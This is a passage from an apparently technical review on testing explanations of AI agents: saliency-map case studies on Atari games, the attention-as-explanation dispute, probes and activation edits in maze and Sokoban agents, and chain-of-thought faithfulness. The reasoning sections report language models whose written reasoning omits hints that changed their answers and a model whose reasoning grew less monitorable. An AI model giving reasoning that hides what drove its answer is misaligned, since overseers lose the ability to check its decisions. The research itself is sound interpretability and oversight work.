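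This is a better result than the ones for spurious classifiers, but the task was easier. The students compared two agents side by side, and the hint pixels had no obvious purpose in the game, so a bright patch over them looked suspicious. Every student also saw the maps second, and some might have changed their minds just from watching the videos again, even without maps. Even so, 13 of the 31 did not pick the control agent.

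### Claims that nobody tested

Usually there are no hint pixels, so researchers have to infer from the maps what an agent is doing. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, all from 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

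Two of the tested claims come from Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet next to a path it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet. In Space Invaders, they turned the aliens' triangular formation upside down, and the agent still fired from the left, as it had learned to do, and failed to clear them. The third claim comes from Rupprecht and colleagues, who suspected that a Seaquest agent did not understand that its submarine was running out of oxygen. They ran more games and found that it died mostly from suffocation, not collisions.

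Eight of the untested claims are from Greydanus and colleagues, including the claim that their Pong agent exploited a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. Some of the other claims seem impossible to test. One is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues don't see what experiment could refute a "misunderstanding". One could at least replace the diver with an enemy and check whether the agent acts the same way, but the claim would have to be reworded to predict that it will.

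They recommend a standard form for such claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to represent something about them and therefore behaves in a certain way. Researchers can then check each part separately. For Breakout, the claim might be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

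### Changing the game instead of the pixels

To test such a claim, one has to change the relevant part of the game and leave the rest alone. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Pixels | State of the game | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changes | same | same | adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | changes | changes | same | reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
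| Fat-hand | changes | changes | changes | moving the player to a new position |

Most saliency methods distort the frames an agent sees. When the blur method smears the ball in Pong, the ball's position in the game stays the same, but the agent receives a frame that the game could never have drawn. The opposite problem is what research on causality calls a fat-hand change, which alters more than the tester intended. Moving the player away from an enemy, for example, also changes which pellets are within reach.

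The same change can belong to different categories depending on the claim being tested. Moving all the bricks in Breakout sideways preserves the concept in a claim about tunnels, because the tunnel is still a tunnel. For a claim about the distance between the ball and the tunnel, it would be a fat-hand change.

Atrey and colleagues made their changes with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. They trained agents with A2C on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and made saliency maps using gradients, the blur method, and the object method of Iyer and colleagues. They measured an object's saliency by averaging the map's values over a box around the object.

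If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels through the bricks, a tunnel should be about equally bright in the saliency map wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues took a frame where the tunnel was bright and moved the bricks sideways. The tunnel became brighter when they moved it to the right and dimmer when they moved it to the left. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right of the screen, they also moved the ball and paddle to the left along with the bricks, but the original pattern did not return. They conclude that the saliency depended strongly on location.

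If the map can be trusted, this result refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The agent might still aim at tunnels where its own play usually creates them, since it would have little experience with others. Atrey and colleagues measured only how the map changed, not where the agent sent the ball. To find out whether the agent or the map was at fault, one would have to let the agent play on from the altered frames and count how often the ball went into the tunnel.

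**The score.** The number on the screen that shows the score was often as bright in the Amidar maps as the player. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used it as a guide to where it was on its usual route, and changed the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
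- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

All four changes reduced the reward, by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed. For the object method, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were 0.274, 0.142, 0.041 and 0.119, in the order of the list. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of these is statistically significant, but three are significant by the p-values in their appendix. All four correlations are weak, and part of them may come from how Atrey and colleagues handled early deaths. After a death, they set the saliency to zero and kept the last reward for the remaining steps.

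They conclude that the same saliency can go with very different behaviour. But the maps did help to discover that the displayed score affected how the agent played, which few people would have guessed. The maps did not show how the agent used the score. The drop in reward doesn't show this either, since an agent might play badly when it sees a score of 3,000 at the start of a game simply because it has never seen one there.

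Enemies in Amidar seemed brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency in the object maps showed no consistent pattern, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was significant.

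In the blur maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were slightly brighter when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. Moving the enemies removed nearly all of this effect, and only one still had a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.13). Something else that tends to happen when enemies are close, such as the player being in a certain part of the maze, may have made them brighter. A person who only watched the videos could not have noticed this.

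The result doesn't show that the agent ignored nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured distance by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. But an enemy two steps away in a separate passage may be harmless, while one further along the player's own passage is dangerous. An agent that reacted only to dangerous enemies could therefore produce the same data.

There are other reasons for caution about all three studies. The agents were all trained with one algorithm and played only two games. Atrey and colleagues chose the claims by watching videos for unusual, interesting or popular behaviour, so the failures are weak evidence of how often such claims are wrong. An average over a box can also stay the same while the bright spot moves from one part of the object to another. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary, since they wanted to demonstrate a method, and note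 that repeated changes would not work well for agents with memory.

A more basic difficulty with these case studies is that nobody knew the right answer. Atrey and colleagues assume that a policy should treat equivalent scenes alike, so they count a map that changes between such scenes as evidence against the explanation. But an agent that relies on location would violate this assumption, and a faithful map of it should change. The tester in a planted-feature test knows what the model uses and can attribute an error to the map, whereas a surprising result in these case studies may come from the map, the agent or the person who interpreted the map. Such a result is still enough to reject the interpretation. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them, and this advice doesn't depend on which of the three was at fault.

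### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a shortcut in Pong that nobody had planted. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so agents can learn to follow that paddle instead of the ball. They play well as long as the opponent behaves as usual, so the shortcut can't be detected from their score.

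Delfosse and colleagues built agents that are easier to inspect. These agents first turn each frame into named properties of objects and relations between objects, such as the distance between two paddles, and choose actions only from these. This let them see that an agent's decisions depended on the opponent's paddle, and they report that they changed the agent to prevent this.

They describe the problem as previously unknown, although researchers had been drawing saliency maps of Pong agents for years. This fits the finding about unsuspected signals in X-rays, since a highlighted opponent's paddle looks reasonable to anyone who thinks a good player should watch the opponent. It doesn't prove that the earlier maps were wrong, because the agents in those studies may not have used the shortcut.

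Researchers have since made it much easier to look for such shortcuts. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations of 16 Atari games and used them to show that existing agents fail to generalise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes how the collection grew to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. HackAtari changes values in the game's memory while the game runs, which adds almost nothing to the running time.

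Most of the variations make the games easier. In a harder game, an agent could do worse just because the game is harder, as a person would. But if an agent does worse in an easier game, where a person would do at least as well as before, it probably relied on something that the change removed. For example, a Pong opponent that stands still is easier to beat, but an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball will lose its best clue.

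These variations test agents, but they could also be used to test explanations. A researcher could find a change that makes an agent fail, then check whether an explanation map for the original game had highlighted what changed. Beylier and colleagues did something similar with the recoloured bricks in Breakout. With several hundred variations, researchers could count how often the maps are right and how often they highlight something that turns out not to matter.

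### What simulators make possible

Such changes are much harder to make in a photograph, which has no underlying state where a tester can set the position of a dog. To move the dog, the tester has to cut it out, fill the hole and paste it somewhere else, and the classifier may then respond to the edges or the lighting instead of the new position. A game draws the altered frame with the same program that drew the training frames, so the result looks like any other frame.

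The tester can also let the agent keep playing after the change, as in the closed-loop tests, then restore the original state and try another change. But even a correctly drawn frame can be unusual for the agent, as with the score of 3,000 in Amidar.

Simulators also allow a version of the relabelling test for agents that learn from rewards. Suppose an agent starts each episode in a room with a lamp that is red or green at random, then walks down a corridor and chooses between two identical doors. The lamp's colour is the only clue to which door leads to the reward. An agent that chooses correctly more than half the time, over enough episodes, must have used the lamp's colour.

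Even here, the right answer for a single frame can differ from the right answer for the whole episode. By the time the agent reaches the doors, the lamp is out of sight and the agent has to remember its colour. An accurate map of the last frame might highlight only the doors, while a map of an earlier frame might highlight the lamp even though its colour did not affect the agent's next step. A tester who expected the map to highlight the lamp when the agent chose a door would reject a correct map.

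## Attention weights and written reasoning

Some networks produce what looks like an explanation as part of their normal operation. Networks with attention calculate how much weight to give each part of the input, and language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. The weights and the written reasoning are available without a separate explanation method, but they aren't necessarily faithful. Researchers tested both on language models first.

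### What attention does in an Atari agent

Attention is a weighted average. The network turns each part i of its input, such as a word or a region of a frame, into two lists of numbers, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It also produces a query q, and the parts whose keys match the query get the most weight:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

The network passes on the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. The weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to draw as a heatmap.

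In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an Atari agent whose choice of action can depend on the frame only through attention-weighted averages. The first layers reduce the frame to a grid of 27 × 20 locations. The agent then uses its memory of the previous step to generate four queries, which produce four attention maps per frame. The design did not hurt its play. On a scale where 100% is human performance, its median score over 57 games was 407%, against 285% for a standard network without attention.

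In Ms. Pac-Man, the attention maps followed the paths ahead of the player. In Space Invaders, they had bright spots on both sides of the ship, and the agent moved away when a bullet crossed one. Mott and colleagues call these spots "trip wires". They also blurred parts of a Ms. Pac-Man frame, as Greydanus and colleagues had done. Blurring the region under one attention map mainly affected the policy, while blurring the region under another mainly affected the estimated state-value.

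Two of their tests go beyond looking at the maps. In one, they pasted an extra fish into the frames of Seaquest, at a place and time where none ever appears. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent turned and fired at it. The fish was not part of the game, so it survived, and the agent turned back and fired again. In the other test, they set every attention weight below a tenth of its map's maximum to zero, scaled up the rest and let the agent play on. Over 15 runs per game, its scores were 88% of normal in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points.

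The agent could therefore play about as well without the dim areas, although a loss of 10% or 20% in some games is possible. The bright areas are harder to interpret because the layers before the attention mix information from neighbouring locations and earlier frames. A bright location may carry information about an object next to it, or one that was there a moment ago.

### The dispute over attention in language models

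The same mixing is central to a dispute about language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions. These networks produce a list of numbers for each word, called a hidden state, and attention averages the hidden states to make a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They ran three tests:

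1. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation with gradients was about 0.37. In a simpler network, whose hidden states each depend on a single word, it was about 0.65.
2. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, kept the hidden states the same, and recorded the median change in the output.
3. They searched, one text at a time, for adversarial weights. These differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

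Shuffling the attention weights often made little difference to the output, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. In one negative review, the word "waste" had a high weight. Shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006, and adversarial weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. Medical records that the network classified as diabetic were an exception, because a few words revealed the diagnosis and moving the weight off them changed the prediction.

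Attention weights can have little effect on a network's output when its hidden states carry similar information. Suppose a network scores a review using three hidden states, which contribute −2.0, −1.9 and −2.1 before weighting. Weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give a score of −2.00, and weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) give −2.07. If each state depended only on its own word, the contributions might be −4, 0 and 0, and the same change in weights would move the score from −3.2 to −0.4.

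Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that these tests allow too much freedom in choosing the adversarial weights. The network's attention layer was trained together with its other layers, but the adversarial weights were not produced by any trained model. A film review of 179 words has 179 weights but only one output, so it is easy to find other sets of weights that give the same output. They add that attention may be one of several explanations, so finding another does not make it false.

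They also object that some of the tasks don't need attention. When they made all the weights equal, accuracy on two sets of news articles barely fell, so they dropped those datasets. To measure how much the weights vary with ordinary retraining, they trained eight networks from different random starts. For one group of medical records, the weights varied a lot, which makes the adversarial weights there less surprising.

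Finally, they trained an adversarial model on each dataset. It had to reproduce the original model's predictions on all the texts, but with different attention weights. They then gave the weights to a simple model that looks at each word without its neighbours, and trained it to classify the texts using them. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms:

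| Dataset | Original model | Adversarial model | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original weights | Simple model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

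The adversarial models did about as well as the originals on every dataset except diabetes, although their attention weights were very different. The average divergence was between 0.58 and 0.65, out of a maximum of 0.69. On the film reviews, however, the simple model did worse with the adversarial weights than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original weights capture something meaningful about the words, but they accept that the adversarial models should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

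The simple model shows that the original weights mark informative words, which makes them useful, but it doesn't show that the original network relied on those words. The adversarial model doesn't show that the original network ignored them, because it is a different network and may rely on different words, as a retrained cart may rely on a different sensor. Jain and Wallace's shuffling tests the original network more directly. Shuffled weights are unusual for that network, so there would be good reason to distrust a large change in its output. But if the output stays the same, the placement of the weights can't have mattered much to that prediction.

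Adversarial weights are easier to find for some tasks and training methods than for others. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that they are harder to find when a network also learns to fill in masked words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the adversarial training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training did not produce different weights on those tasks.

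### Testing attention while an agent plays

To run the shuffle test on an agent, a tester would shuffle the attention weights over the locations at every step, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and compare the agent's returns with and without shuffling. For an adversarial test, the tester would search for very different weights that lead to the same play. Jain and Wallace's tolerance of 0.01 would be too loose for this. An agent whose action probabilities shift by 0.01 at every step would choose differently about ten times in 1,000 steps, and one of those choices could lose the game. Equal returns would not show that the play was the same either, because the agent might have switched to an equally good strategy.

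*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the closest known test. Its agent, Mask A3C, multiplies what it sees by an attention map. Inverting the map during play, which swapped its bright and dim areas, lowered the agent's Breakout score to the level of random play, so the map did affect the agent. But inversion is a drastic change, and the agent had never seen such input in training. A milder change that kept most of the weight on the ball might have shown that many different maps support the same play. If anyone has searched for adversarial weights in an agent, the result is not widely known.

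Researchers still present attention maps of robot policies as explanations. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes maps that are bright where a gripper touches a tool, and credits them with "high interpretability". *VLA-Trace* (2026) is more careful because it combines measurements of attention with tests that disable parts of the network. *STAR* (2026) shows why such tests are necessary. It steered a robot policy by changing the network's hidden states, but the attention maps in later layers looked nearly the same with and without the change, and the share of attention on the target object stayed close to normal. Information in such a network can therefore affect the robot's actions without showing up in the maps.

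### Testing written reasoning in language models

A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it produces before its answer. The model that makes the decision also writes the explanation, unlike in *SySLLM*, where a language model describes another agent's behaviour. Researchers mostly test written reasoning by adding something to the prompt to influence the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

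In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased multiple-choice prompts by adding a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, or by reordering the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The written reasoning almost never mentioned the bias and gave other grounds for the wrong answer.

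In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered a model's written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with meaningless filler. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions. If a model would have given the same answer without the reasoning, it may be writing a justification after the fact.

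These models lacked the extensive reasoning training that later ones received. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models that had it by putting hints in their prompts. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning less useful for checking what the model is doing.

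The two kinds of test can disagree. A model's written reasoning may omit a hint even though the answer depends on every step it wrote, or mention the hint even though the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

### Driving policies that explain their manoeuvres

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study policies that look at a road scene, write a short text and then plan a path. The text describes the scene, justifies a move and names a manoeuvre, such as "lane keeping". They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness:

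- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** the text causes the action. If a tester replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car should turn right, even though the road ahead suggests otherwise.
- **Behavioural faithfulness:** the scene, the text and the path are consistent with one another. A tester can check this from recordings.

They treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness, because a policy could plan its path directly from the image and write text that matches. But consistency is necessary only if the policy uses words as people do. If writing "turn right" made a car turn left, its text would be inconsistent with its action but would still have caused it.

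Foutter and colleagues compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning that improved its planned paths. Across 200 scenes, the paths often got better even when a human annotator found that the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is weak evidence of better reasoning.

They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge five links, from whether the description fits the scene to whether the path fits the justification. The critic learned from labels by the language model Gemini, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. During reinforcement learning, the policy earned reward for a small distance from a human driver's path and for consistency according to the critic. The table shows results from about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training in the United States:

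| Training | Distance from the human path | All five links consistent | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Path, plus a test that swaps the reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Path and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Rewarding consistency therefore improved behavioural faithfulness, but the paths were about 4% further from the human driver's than when training rewarded only the path. Part of the gain may reflect Gemini's preferences, since Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the results. The main evaluations don't show whether mechanistic faithfulness improved, because they don't test whether overwriting the written reasoning changes the car's course. The policy trained with swapped reasoning might have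 done better on such a test than its consistency suggests.

Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes. The policy trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both text and path in 7.6% of them, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model. That is about five scenes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. Measured separately, the policy's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes and its text in only 18.2%, so in at least nine scenes the car seemed to react to something its written reasoning had not taken into account. Some of these reactions may be coincidences, but they would be expected if information from the image reaches the path without passing through the text.

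### Deciding whether to speak

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) altered the reasoning of an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of these points, for example to correct a mistake. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, can decide with or without written reasoning. The untrained assistant interrupted at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it decided without reasoning. When it reasoned first, this fell to 23.2%, but it missed 57.9% of the occasions to speak. A version trained to decide directly made better decisions overall than any version that reasoned, but it produced no written reasoning to inspect.

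When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of the decisions changed. When they replaced all of it with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, so disturbing the reasoning in any way seems to push the assistant back to its habit of interrupting. The 27.7% therefore may not show that the assistant depended on what it had written, which is the usual interpretation. Only the difference of 12.6 percentage points suggests that the content of the first half mattered. Even this could be too high, because half of a real argument resembles normal reasoning more than filler does. Reasoning taken from another conversation would be a stricter control.

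Similarly, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations could barely predict the decision before the reasoning began, and did little better three-quarters of the way through, but was almost perfect at the end. Mendi and Bent take this as evidence that the decision forms during the reasoning, whereas other work from 2026 found answers encoded before the reasoning starts. The late jump is weaker evidence than it looks, because the assistant may already have written its conclusion by then.

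They also tried to train for faithfulness. One version of the assistant earned a reward of 1 for each correct decision, and another earned 1.3 if the decision was correct and completing the reasoning had also changed it. They trained each version three times and measured the difference between filler and half the reasoning:

| Training | Difference in changed decisions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
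| None | 12.6 |
| Reward for correct decisions | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Extra reward for dependence on the reasoning | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

The extra reward did not raise the difference above that of the untrained assistant. Mendi and Bent suggest that the assistant could earn the reward by depending on the presence of a text, whatever it contained, because the reward had no filler control. Runs with the same reward also varied enough that a single run of each version could have made either one look better.

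These results are compatible with the improvement from Pinocchio, which rewarded consistency between text and action. A policy can become more consistent by better describing the actions it would have taken anyway. Mendi and Bent rewarded a change in the decision itself, which is closer to mechanistic faithfulness.

Both studies score decisions one at a time. An assistant that wrongly stays silent can still correct the mistake a moment later, while an interruption may change the rest of the conversation. Foutter and colleagues compare planned paths with recordings without letting the car drive on, which they name as a limitation. A closed-loop test would overwrite the reasoning at one step in a simulator and leave the later steps alone. If the new text is "turn right" and the car starts to turn but steers back at the next step, the text controlled that one action but didn't determine the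 route.

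## Intervening on an agent's internal representations

Blurring the ball in Pong affects everything an agent's network computes from the ball, such as its position, its speed and whether the paddle can reach it. If the agent then misses, the tester knows that the ball mattered, but not which of these the agent relied on. One way to separate them is to find where the network represents each one and change it there.

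### What a probe can show

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something a person can name from these numbers. For every possible answer k, it computes a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights that researchers fit on examples with known answers. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. Suppose one layer of the delivery robot's network has two activations, and the weights for "low battery" are (1, −2). Activations of (3, 1) score 1, while (1, 3) scores −5.

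The same weights can be used to edit the activations. Adding (1, −2) to (1, 3) gives (2, 1) and raises the score from −5 to 0. If the network uses this direction to represent a low battery, the robot should now act as if its battery were lower.

These methods come from work on vision and language. Network dissection, from 2017, compared the image regions where single units of a classifier were active with regions that people had labelled, such as lamps. TCAV, which did best in the hospital-tag study, uses directions in activation space instead of single units. It trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for images of a concept, such as stripes, from those for random images. The direction that best separates them is the concept vector, and TCAV measures how the output changes with a small step along it.

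A probe can also learn the task on its own instead of finding what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this in language models with control tasks, in which every word gets a random label. The network can't have learned those labels, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised them. A trustworthy probe does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

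Even then, the network may not use the information the probe finds. For example, the cart's network ignores its wheel counter, but a probe could predict the counter's reading almost perfectly from the network's representation of the satellite position.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave robot policies correct, empty or altered instructions. A probe on the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. On tasks where the scene made the goal obvious, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time with an empty instruction and 100% with the correct one. On tasks where the scene left the goal ambiguous, an empty instruction cut its success from 98% to 12%. The probe's accuracy did not show this difference in how much the policy depended on the instruction. Another policy, π0.5, completed its task in 29 of 30 runs when instructed not to.

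### Blinding an agent to an obstacle

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which it runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin. They computed attributions for learned features in a hidden layer instead of for pixels. They then edited the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to certain hazards, and checked which hazards made the edited agents fail.

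This test is demanding because the edit had to leave the rest of the agent's behaviour unchanged. If the researchers had misread a feature, the edited agent might still have avoided the hazard, or it might have started to fail elsewhere. Feature names can still be misleading. One feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" often responds to platforms without a buzzsaw, although every example chosen to illustrate it contains one.

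Hilton and colleagues also found that a feature sometimes became active when nothing in the frame matched it, so a pixel map would have had no object to highlight. These "hallucinations" explained some errors in the estimated state-value, but were too brief to affect the agent's actions. The analysis relied on CoinRun's levels being program-generated, which led them to suggest that agents become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied. If so, an agent trained on a single fixed game may be harder to analyse in this way.

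Two studies of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, mainly read its internal representations rather than editing them. McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained probes for human chess concepts at different layers and stages of training. The probes showed where and when each concept could be decoded, but not whether AlphaZero's moves depended on it. Schut and colleagues (2025) searched the activations for concepts that human players might lack and had grandmasters study positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. The concept vectors were therefore useful for teaching, but this doesn't show that AlphaZero used them, since well-chosen positions could teach a player something either way.

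### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes fetched it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

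About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues compared pictures of these channels for different cheese positions and found 11 with active spots that moved with the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

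The replacement was tested in 200 mazes, at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. It changed the agent's most likely move there in 40% of cases when the new values came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also some other information.

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to 5.5. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each target square. On 13 × 13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Over ten steps, that difference doubles the chance of taking the direct path without a wrong move, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Putting real cheese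 on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese.

They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top-right corner had an effect only when they added it. If these vectors simply set the strength of a goal, adding and subtracting them should both have changed the agent's behavior. Perhaps a network that has already detected the cheese doesn't respond to a stronger signal, but the experiment can't confirm this.

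*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target*, a follow-up study in a game with coloured keys, still lists replication in other environments and architectures as the most important open task.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

The maze study located one object. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan, which does not appear on the screen.

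Bush and colleagues use a version of Sokoban in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Some pushes can't be undone and make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game for trying out moves. Its network has three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square. The network runs its computation three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each run a tick.

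They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that this agent would represent a plan through two concepts for each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction next time.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square and, if so, in which direction next time.

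Both concepts have five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct labels come from what the agent does later in the episode.

Bush and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probes took as input the 32 numbers for one square, so they had only 32 × 5 = 160 weights and little capacity to compute a route themselves. Other probes took a 3 × 3 block of squares. Baseline probes received the contents of the same squares on the board instead of the agent's activations. The agent never revisits many squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore scored the probes with macro F1, which gives all five answers equal weight.

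The probes on the agent's activations did far better than the baselines at all three layers. Using a 3 × 3 block as input helped the baselines a lot but barely helped the activation probes, which suggests that the network stores information about each square's future at that square. But the baselines are easy to beat, because a single square of the board contains little information about a route across the board. Beating them shows that the network combines information from other squares, which it could do without planning.

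### How the plan forms

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew from tick to tick, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In some levels, the arrows first marked a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. Bush and colleagues compare this process to bidirectional search, an algorithm that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

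They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks. Since the labels are the agent's own later moves, the arrows increasingly matched what it went on to do. But a network that gradually settled on one route without comparing alternatives could produce the same rise. So the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from the individual examples, and the interventions provide the evidence that it acts on them.

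### Pushing the agent onto a worse route

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They tried to make it take the long one by adding the probe's weights for an answer to the 32 numbers at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

In one set of levels, the agent had a short and a long route to the boxes, and in the other, it could push one of the boxes to its target by a short or a long route. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector that pointed the agent or the box onto the long route, but stopped adding it once the agent had made that move. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

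As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table shows the success rates, averaged over five probes, with standard deviations:

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained | Agent's route: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
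| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

This is a strong test because the agent must still solve the puzzle, but with a worse solution. An edit that only damaged the network would probably have left the agents stuck, but they finished the puzzle. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also moved to the long route, so the edit seems to have changed the plan and not only the next move.

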